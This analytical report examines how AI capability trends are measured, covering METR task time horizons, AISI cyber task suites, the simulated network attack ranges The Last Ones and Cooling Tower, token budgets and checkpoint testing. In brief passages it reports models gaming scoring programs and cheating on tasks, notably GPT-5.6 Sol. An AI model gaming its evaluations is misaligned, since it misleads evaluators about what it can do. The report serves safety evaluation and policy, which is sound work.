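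Whether a rise in time horizon looks gradual or sudden depends on the choice of axis. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 293-minute tasks half the time, and that its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the same for 719-minute tasks. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, the same gain is about 1.3 doublings, which is a large step but not an unprecedented one.

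Time horizons may grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow roughly exponentially as the task gets harder for them. If so, a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty will have a time horizon that keeps doubling. An observer could reasonably call that progress steady or explosive.

The best reply is to use units that mean something outside the test. An hour is always the same length, and an attack is either completed or not. A government worried about attacks that take 40 hours of expert work needs to know when a model will be able to carry one out, rather than whether one model is "twice as capable" as another.

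This reply works for thresholds that can be stated in those units, but human time is a less reliable unit than it appears. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at the same tasks from METR's code. If faster workers cut every task's time by the same factor, every time horizon would shrink but the doubling time would stay the same. If they sped up harder tasks more, the doubling time would also change. The mix of tasks and the statistical method also affect the estimates.

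A count of completed attacks doesn't depend on how fast anyone works, but it has all the drawbacks of all-or-nothing scoring. The attacks also differ in how much harm they do, so five break-ins on poorly protected networks may matter less than one on a well-defended network.

Even when capability is measured in natural units such as hours, a developer has to choose how to extend the trend. Suppose four model generations have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the threshold is 64 hours. If each new model adds 4 hours, as the latest one did, models will reach the threshold in 14 generations. If each new model doubles the horizon, they will reach it in three. Doubling clearly fits the past scores better, so a developer should plan for three, but measuring in hours doesn't guarantee that the doubling will continue.

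Stretching or compressing a graph's axis doesn't change the order or dates of events, such as when one model gets partway through an attack, a later one sometimes finishes it, and a third finishes it reliably. Months are a more dependable measure of the gaps between these events than model generations, because a company that releases one large upgrade a year will seem to make bigger jumps than a company that releases the same progress in six parts. A developer can also compare the number of months directly with the time it needs to build safeguards.

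## Task time horizons from GPT-4 to late 2026

METR's time horizon for software work is the best-known series of model results in units that are meaningful outside the test. METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and both large cyber attacks and automated AI research require long stretches of this kind of work. The time horizon doesn't measure danger directly, since a model that can finish a ten-hour programming job may still be unable to break into a computer system. Other evaluators have since applied the method to cyber attacks alone.

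### From task times to a time horizon

METR first times people on each task. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5 hours.

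Next, METR runs each model six times on every task, or about 1,000 runs in all. A program scores the results, and staff look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time for a task:

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)**

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the curve crosses 50% at:

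**50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)**

For the 80% horizon, the left side has to equal ln(4), or about 1.39, which gives 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

Suppose an invented model has α = 6 and β = 1. Its 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The curve gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 88% |
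| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 12% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 2% |

The time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Real curves can be much flatter than this one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's first published horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, and that the 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Those two horizons imply a β of about 0.4, which gives the model about a one in three chance of completing a 16-hour task. With a β of 1 and the same 50% horizon, the chance would be 15%.

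The two horizons aren't fully independent measurements, as one of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon paper warns in a note for METR. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit a model's results on easy and hard tasks separately. If a model does better on very hard tasks, the curve flattens, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall. The horizons for Opus 4.5 therefore don't necessarily show that it improved on hard tasks without becoming more reliable on easier ones.

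A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks.

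METR calculates its error bars by repeating the horizon calculation many times on random samples of its tasks. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results. A sample with harder tasks produces a shorter horizon for the same model, so the interval reflects variation in which tasks are sampled.

### The published series

METR (2026) replaced its original tasks in January with a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models measured on the old set, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. The other models were no longer available, needed major changes to the software that connects them to the tools, or had been too far behind the frontier to matter to the trend.

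In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The table shows whether each value is from before or after the correction.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | roughly 2–7 minutes | before |
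| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | roughly 20–80 minutes | after |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | roughly 30–120 minutes | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | roughly 2–7 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 53 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min, on the original tasks | after |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | probably wider than 3–12 hours | after |
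| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit | after |

The intervals marked "roughly" are approximations based on METR's rule of thumb that error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Lee (2026) read the figures for o1, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 off METR's chart after the correction, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

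Opus 4.5 has had three official time horizons: 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, 5 hours 20 minutes on the January set and 4 hours 53 minutes after the correction. These differences are far smaller than its confidence interval. The January set raised GPT-5's horizon much more, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. As a result, Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original tasks to 1.5 times on the January set, although neither model had changed. Measured in doublings, the gap between them was nearly twice as large on the original tasks.

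### Seven months, 131 days, 89 days

METR's original paper, from March 2025, covered models released since 2019 and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months. The January 2026 analysis produced several doubling times, depending on the starting date:

| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All models since 2019 | about 196 days |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days |

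Much of the drop in doubling time from seven months to 89 days comes from the choice of dates rather than a sudden acceleration. Adding new tasks and another year of models shortened the long-run doubling time only from about 213 days to 196. The 131-day and 89-day estimates come from the same January analysis and use the same tasks and method. They differ because the trend was steeper for models released since 2024.

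That steeper trend is probably at least partly real, because it also appears on the original tasks. Nine months after the original paper, METR estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold since its publication, which is 2.6 doublings, or one every three and a half months. Both figures predate the March correction, but that makes little difference. If a two-year series contains eight doublings, lowering the last model's horizon by 20% removes about a third of one doubling.

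Errors in the human times could matter more. Most of METR's longer tasks have only estimated times, with no timed human attempts. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong. In the January analysis, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days. If METR's estimates for the longer tasks were twice the true values and its times for the shorter tasks were correct, Opus 4.5's horizon would be about 160 minutes. The doubling time would then be 193 days, and the acceleration would almost disappear.

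The long-run trend is much more robust, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so a twofold error at one end hardly changes the slope. METR found that an exponential curve fit the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The method doesn't build in exponential growth, because it estimates each model's horizon without using release dates.

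For someone worried about a particular task, it is more useful to know how long models take to go from rarely completing it to completing it reliably. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) interprets METR's work as evidence that models surge from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years, and disputes that picture. METR's formula gives a rough estimate of 4.4/β doublings to go from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a fixed length. With a β of 1, that is about 13 months at a doubling time of 89 days, or about two and a half years at the older pace of seven months. With Opus 4.5's flatter curve, it would be more than two and a half years even at the faster pace.

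By this estimate, the average success rate at a given task length changes over several model generations, so testers should be able to anticipate the change. Models could still go from failing a particular dangerous task to passing it within one generation, since GPT-5 either always passed or always failed about two thirds of the 90-minute to 3-hour tasks.

### Where the measurements broke down

To estimate a horizon well, METR needs some tasks that a model usually completes and others that it usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of the second kind. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The expanded set had 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, but Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once.

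When a model fails so few tasks, where its curve falls to 50% depends on a handful of results. Lee notes that this made it hard to put any upper limit on Opus 4.6's ability, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but nobody could say by how much. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

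In June 2026 METR obtained three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and didn't consider the figures robust. Suppose a model completes a task honestly in three of six runs, cheats in two and fails in one. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success and 75% if the tester drops those two runs. Differences of that size across a hundred tasks could change the horizon by a factor of several if the model's curve were as flat as Opus 4.5's.

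No way of scoring cheating is obviously correct. When a model exploits a faulty scoring program, the result doesn't show whether it can do the task. Counting cheating as failure could make a capable model look weak, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating it. Finding a way around the rules can also be a worrying skill in itself.

METR has also never promised to measure every important model. In early September 2026, it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. METR has limited staff and tends to prioritise models whose results it needs for a risk assessment.

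Gaps like these can make steady progress look sudden. Opus 4.6's horizon was about two and a half times that of Opus 4.5, its predecessor from the same company, but only about twice that of GPT-5.2, which METR had measured in between. If METR had skipped GPT-5.2, the frontier would seem to have grown about two and a half times in one step.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two main changes to the tasks. Some should take people far longer than any in the original set, and others are more open-ended.

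METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Second-hand reports put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), between the two faster figures from January. If that figure is right, the trend neither clearly slowed nor clearly accelerated during 2026. It is weaker evidence than METR's January figures, though, because the reports don't give its confidence interval or the dates it covers. Newsroom America says the original chart showed a doubling time of four months, but METR's first paper gave seven months, and four months matches the more recent models.

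Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI models, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, though that result doesn't show how close any of them came to being useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The likely reason is the way companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weaker results didn't surprise him.

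Dangerous skills differ in how easily a computer can check success. A program can often confirm that an attack on a computer network worked, so companies could in principle train models to do this in the same way they train them to code. Planning a long research programme involves more judgement, so the smooth trend in coding may be a poor guide to when models will be able to do it.

### When a tenfold gain is easy

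METR treats every doubling of task length as an equal increase in difficulty. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysing METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human completion time with a curve that could bend but never fall. They fitted one curve to all the models, so it shows how human time converts into difficulty for AI.

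The curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are barely harder for an AI model. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same size on METR's chart.

To check that the new curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks, then repeatedly fitted their two new models to about four fifths of the families and predicted success on the rest. Their baseline was a version of METR's method that makes success fall off equally steeply for every AI model, because this version predicted better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. Both new models predicted better than this baseline on all 12. Most of the gain came from AI models with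 horizons of about 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these were outside METR's 95% intervals.

As that last result shows, METR's intervals account for which tasks happen to be in the sample, but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. If the shape is wrong, the true horizon can be outside the interval more than one time in twenty.

In the 21 months between GPT-4, with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and o1, at about 40 minutes, models crossed nearly all of the range where difficulty rises little with task length. Part of their apparent progress was therefore easy. Later models doubled their horizons at least as fast, even though difficulty rose more steeply with task length. This makes their progress more impressive and suggests that difficulty-based measures might show more acceleration than the chart does.

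Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. When they calculated each model's overall ability on the tasks without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where its estimates of human time are inaccurate.

A developer that uses the trend for warning has more reason to worry about the long end of the scale. The existing tasks reach only about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the relationship stays straight beyond that. If there is another flat stretch between, say, 40 and 400 hours, models could cross it very quickly, and a developer that had counted on more than three doublings of warning would get much less. Nguyen and Fithian's plots can reveal such a stretch, but only once someone builds and tests tasks of that length.

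### Unrealistic tasks and uncertain human times

Some critics think the measure has more serious problems than its curve. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or become dangerous. He considers the tasks contrived and describes the people METR timed as a very small, biased sample.

The case against the tasks relies largely on METR's own admissions. A program has to be able to score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. METR also divided its longer tasks by "messiness", meaning how much they resemble real work in its awkward features. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks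 the paper should have presented that as its main result.

METR largely accepts the description. According to METR's note on the limits of its method, a model with a horizon of X hours can't take over all work shorter than X hours, partly because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Horizons also vary by subject. They are similar in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. On one set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model would succeed.

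METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than the level. METR reports similar exponential trends in other subjects, with different absolute horizons. If messy work made every model's horizon ten times shorter, the doubling time would stay the same and models would reach any given level a little over three doublings later. This defence is reasonable if the penalty for messiness stays constant. The November results are a reason to doubt that it will, since training that rewards checkable answers could widen the gap between checkable tasks and messy work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is already widening on companies' own research work, although OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports rising success on such work.

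Realism matters less for some dangerous tasks than for office work. A criminal who attacks thousands of poorly protected computers can choose only the tidy targets. An attack on a particular well-defended organisation is closer to the messy half of tasks, because defenders respond and mistakes can alert them.

The human times are a weaker part of the method. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task, but for 29% of tasks it had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate. The successful times may not be typical, because METR leaves out failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting each failure as evidence that the task takes longer would lengthen the estimated times, and using an ordinary average would lengthen them by about 25%. However, METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts who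 already know the project, which fits the tenfold gap between its own engineers and outside contractors.

Most of these choices scale all the times by a similar factor, which doesn't change the doubling time, and METR found that adding random errors to the human times also made little difference. This answers much of Witkin's complaint about the sample for the long-run trend. It doesn't help show when models reach a threshold stated in hours, or resolve Cunningham's worry about the longest tasks, which matter most for current models.

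### Steps within the error bars

The overall rise in METR's chart is far too large for chance to explain. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon grew about 200-fold, or nearly eight doublings, while the error bars for the older models were about one doubling either way.

The individual steps are much less certain. The intervals for GPT-4 and o1 are far apart, but those models were released 21 months apart, with many others in between. The intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 barely overlap, and METR measured OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 between them. No step between neighbouring frontier models in the table is clearly outside its error bars. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would lower all their scores together, and METR says that comparisons between models are a bit more precise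 than the separate intervals suggest.

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks the most like a jump. The horizon rose from 4.9 hours to 12 in about ten weeks. Starting from Opus 4.5's value, it would have reached 8.6 hours on the 89-day trend and 6.2 hours on the old seven-month trend. Both values are within Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the measurement is too imprecise to distinguish a jump from either trend. The same is true for Claude Mythos Preview, so any evidence that it was a jump has to come from other tests.

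The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. The hypothetical developer needed the same amount of time to test its models, report the results and build its safeguards. A successor would need a horizon of more than 66 hours to be clearly above that interval, but METR's longest tasks at the time took about 30 hours.

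## Cyber scores across successive models

METR's software tasks measure hacking skill only indirectly. Anthropic and AISI also test hacking directly, using short security puzzles and complete simulated networks.

### Security puzzles

Most of the puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. A computer can check the flag immediately, so testers can easily repeat the same challenges on every new model.

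Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) calls 2024 a "zero to one" moment for cyber skills. In less than a year, Claude models went from solving under a quarter of the challenges in one public set, written for high-school competitions, to solving nearly all of them. Public challenges can end up in a model's training data, so Anthropic also wrote new ones, and it is confident that the improvement was real.

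Cybench, another public benchmark, was much harder for the same models. Anthropic's best model solved about 5% of it in early 2024. A year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts. By July 2026 the score was about 93%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) rejected Cybench as an indicator of cyber risk because it was saturated.

These scores are compatible with steady progress. The odds of solving a challenge rose about 9.5-fold in the first year and about 27-fold over the next 16 months, or roughly 12-fold a year. The comparison is crude because models may have reached 93% well before July 2026, and because scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model with an 8% chance of solving each challenge on each try would solve about a third of them within five tries. Scores more than a year apart also can't show whether performance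 jumped with any single model.

The puzzles test skills separately, and early 2025 models were much worse at combining them. On realistic networks of about 50 machines, they couldn't complete an attack on their own, but they could with software tools that security researchers had built for the purpose. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that better models might make parts of such a toolkit obsolete. Thirteen months later, a model finished AISI's simulated company attack unaided for the first time.

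### Results by difficulty level

AISI has its own suite of short cyber tasks, which it sorts by how much experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the make-up of the 70 tasks that it uses for comparisons over time, out of 96 in the full suite:

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
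| Apprentice | Roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the rate was just over 10% in early 2024 and had since reached 50%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete any expert-level task.

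AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at these tasks 73% of the time in April 2026.

Apprentice-level scores gave some warning of this, because they had been climbing for about a year before any model completed an expert task. But a score of zero on the expert tasks did not show how fast expert scores would rise once they started. The smaller set has only eight expert tasks, so a model that learns to do one more reliably gains 12.5 points.

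Some of the rise may also come from changes in testing. AISI's chart for the easier levels goes back to 2022 and shows results from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Its chart for the two harder levels covers models since August 2025, which were tested with a limit of 50 million. A model given more tokens can work for longer and recover from more mistakes.

Better software around a model also raises its scores. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave one leading model, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the unoptimised one needed. A series of tests that all use the same simple set-up is easier to interpret, but it will miss gains that an attacker could get from better tools.

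AISI's long-run charts also show the best score so far, so their lines can never fall. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite. So a developer concerned with one dangerous task can't assume that every new model will be at least as good at it.

### A time horizon for cyber attack

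AISI uses METR's method to convert results on the short tasks into a cyber time horizon. It has timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. For its main series, AISI uses an 80% success rate and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. With that cap, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

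In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for models since late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason step by step. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but the choice of dates probably explains part of it. The chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to early 2023, and AISI called the 8-month estimate an upper bound. METR also got shorter doubling times when it left out older models.

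The newer doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% time horizons for software tasks over a similar period. The similarity is reassuring, although many of the same models appear in both series.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored far above both trend lines. AISI could not tell whether these scores were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

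AISI could establish that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above the trend but not how far above, because the models failed too few of its tasks. METR's tasks had the same limitation. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth when AISI removed the token cap.

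Two companies produced such results in the same month, so a fluke in one company's training is a less likely explanation. But both models attempted the same six long tasks, and if those happen to be unusually easy for AI, both horizons are too high. AISI also had only a few human times for these tasks. Testing later models on this suite can't resolve the doubt, because scores can't exceed 100%. AISI would need longer tasks, and it would have to run older models on them to redraw the trend.

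### How the token cap affects the trend

AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the latest models' success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons for them. However, the cap means the series understates what these models can do.

AISI finds that current models generally need more tokens for longer tasks: thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Mythos Preview's success on 8-to-12-hour tasks within the cap suggests that it used tokens more efficiently than earlier models and was also more skilled.

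When AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, which made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper.

A steeper trend would leave less warning time. If the 4.7-month trend became 60% steeper with more tokens, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months, and three doublings would take just under 9 months instead of 14. The hypothetical developer that needed 11 months to prepare would then run out of time, even though the capped tests suggested it had enough. This calculation is only an illustration, because AISI measured the 60% difference and the 4.7-month doubling time over different periods.

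AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes tests with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Until late 2025, extra tokens had rarely changed results, because models lost track of their work and couldn't recover from failures. A budget that was adequate for one generation can therefore be too small for the next, and scores will then understate the progress between them.

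With a budget of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because many tasks are each repeated several times. A criminal who cares about one target has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, so the horizon measured under that cap is more useful for tracking progress than for judging danger.

### The Last Ones

AISI built its cyber ranges because real attacks combine many skills. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take an expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones.

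The range is easier to attack than a well-defended company. It has no human defenders and lacks some common security tools, and a model can set off alerts without penalty. Its builders also put in vulnerabilities that make a complete attack possible.

The table combines AISI's results with figures that Anterola and colleagues collected. The later results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

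| Model | Release | Average steps out of 32 | Finished runs | Token budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 10 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 100 million for 5 runs, 10 million for the others |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 100 million for 5 runs, 10 million for the others |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 100 million |
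| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 100 million |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | tested by May 2026 | not stated | 6 of 10 | 100 million |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 100 million |
| Strongest US models, unnamed | tested by August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 100 million |

Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, say the model finished 2 of 10 runs, whereas AISI says it finished 3. With so few runs, the difference has little effect on any conclusion.

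Some of the zeros are only weak evidence that a model was unable to finish the range. No model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so GPT-4o would probably have failed its 10-million-token runs even if it had been much stronger. Opus 4.5 failed 15 times, but only five of those runs had the full budget. A model with a true success rate of 45% would still fail five runs in a row 5% of the time.

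### Average steps and finished runs compared

The average number of steps rose fairly evenly, by 5 to 6.5 at a time, although the intervals between increases varied. The average was 11 for Opus 4.5, 16 for Opus 4.6 three months later, and 22 for Mythos Preview two months after that. By August 2026 the strongest models averaged 28.5.

The number of finished runs changes more suddenly. Opus 4.6 had no recorded completions, and Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs. As in the earlier example, chance could explain that jump on its own. Including other models from the same months strengthens the evidence. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 together finished none of their 20 full-length runs, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 finished 6 of 20. If all four models were equally good, all six successes would come from the newer pair about 1% of the time.

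The two measures are also less independent than they look. Mythos Preview's three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across ten runs. The other seven averaged just under 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16. Much of the apparently smooth rise therefore comes from the finished runs. This suggests that a model that got past some difficult point could often continue to the end. Opus 4.6's runs would have varied too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models were nearly equal on the early steps.

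The earlier calculation with 32 equally hard, independent steps supports this. It implies that a model averaging 16 steps would finish about one run in five, and a model averaging 22 would finish nearly half. The actual completion rates were lower, probably because many runs got stuck at the same few steps.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6, and finished once in ten attempts. So Opus 4.6, which never finished, might have done so occasionally if AISI had run it 50 or 100 times. The change in April 2026 was probably from rare to fairly frequent success, rather than from complete inability.

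This is moderately good evidence for gradual progress, because the average rose visibly before the first completion. But the rise came late, since Opus 4.5 reached 11 steps only five months before Mythos Preview finished the range, and Opus 4.6 reached 16 only two months before. AISI counts the April models' gains among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen since it began testing.

Results on other ranges suggest caution about generalizing from one network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested frontier systems on an open set of ranges, found that they could complete a substantial share of realistic attack tasks but weren't yet reliable from start to finish. Their results varied between repeated runs, and they often fell for decoys. A defended network might therefore stop a model that finishes The Last Ones in most attempts.

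### A stronger version under the same name

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its development. The earlier one finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but couldn't complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the range's ordinary computer network. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

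The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes real improvement more likely, and AISI thinks later versions of a model can bring notable jumps without a new release.

If so, a developer that tests only at release can miss a dangerous gain in a model it has already cleared. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners, so the difference affected a model in use. AISI published the two sets of results about a month apart, so even the three-month testing interval in Anthropic's first policy would not have guaranteed a test in between.

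Testing every saved version in full would be impractical because a developer may produce a great many. The developer could run a short set of tests on each version it plans to deploy, inside or outside the company, and repeat the full set if the scores improve. A test report should also identify the version tested. Anterola and colleagues pair the newer checkpoint's 6 completions with an average of 22 steps, but AISI reported that average for the earlier checkpoint, which had half as many completions. Their table therefore presents results from two checkpoints as if they came from a single model.

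Had AISI tested only the newer version, Anthropic's record would have gone straight from no completions to six.

### How soon open models follow

A score for a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, can give early warning about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies, and users can remove its safeguards.

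In mid-2026 AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time of testing, matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only Opus 4.5 on the ranges. It averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones. AISI warned that the estimate didn't show whether open models would repeat the April jump.

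Kimi K3 partly answered that within weeks. Its single completion came about three months after Mythos Preview's first ones, though the model was still well short of Mythos Preview's average. On a test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, it scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 flaws.

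Defenders who see a new attack skill in a closed model may therefore have only a few months before it appears in a model they can't control. That warning is useful even if the closed model itself came as a surprise.

### An alarm at the first completion

Anterola and colleagues propose using the cyber range The Last Ones to set a common alarm level for all developers. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the range was distinguishable from zero. The test would fix the number of runs, the software around the model, and the token budget, set at 100 million, so that no developer could avoid the alarm by testing less.

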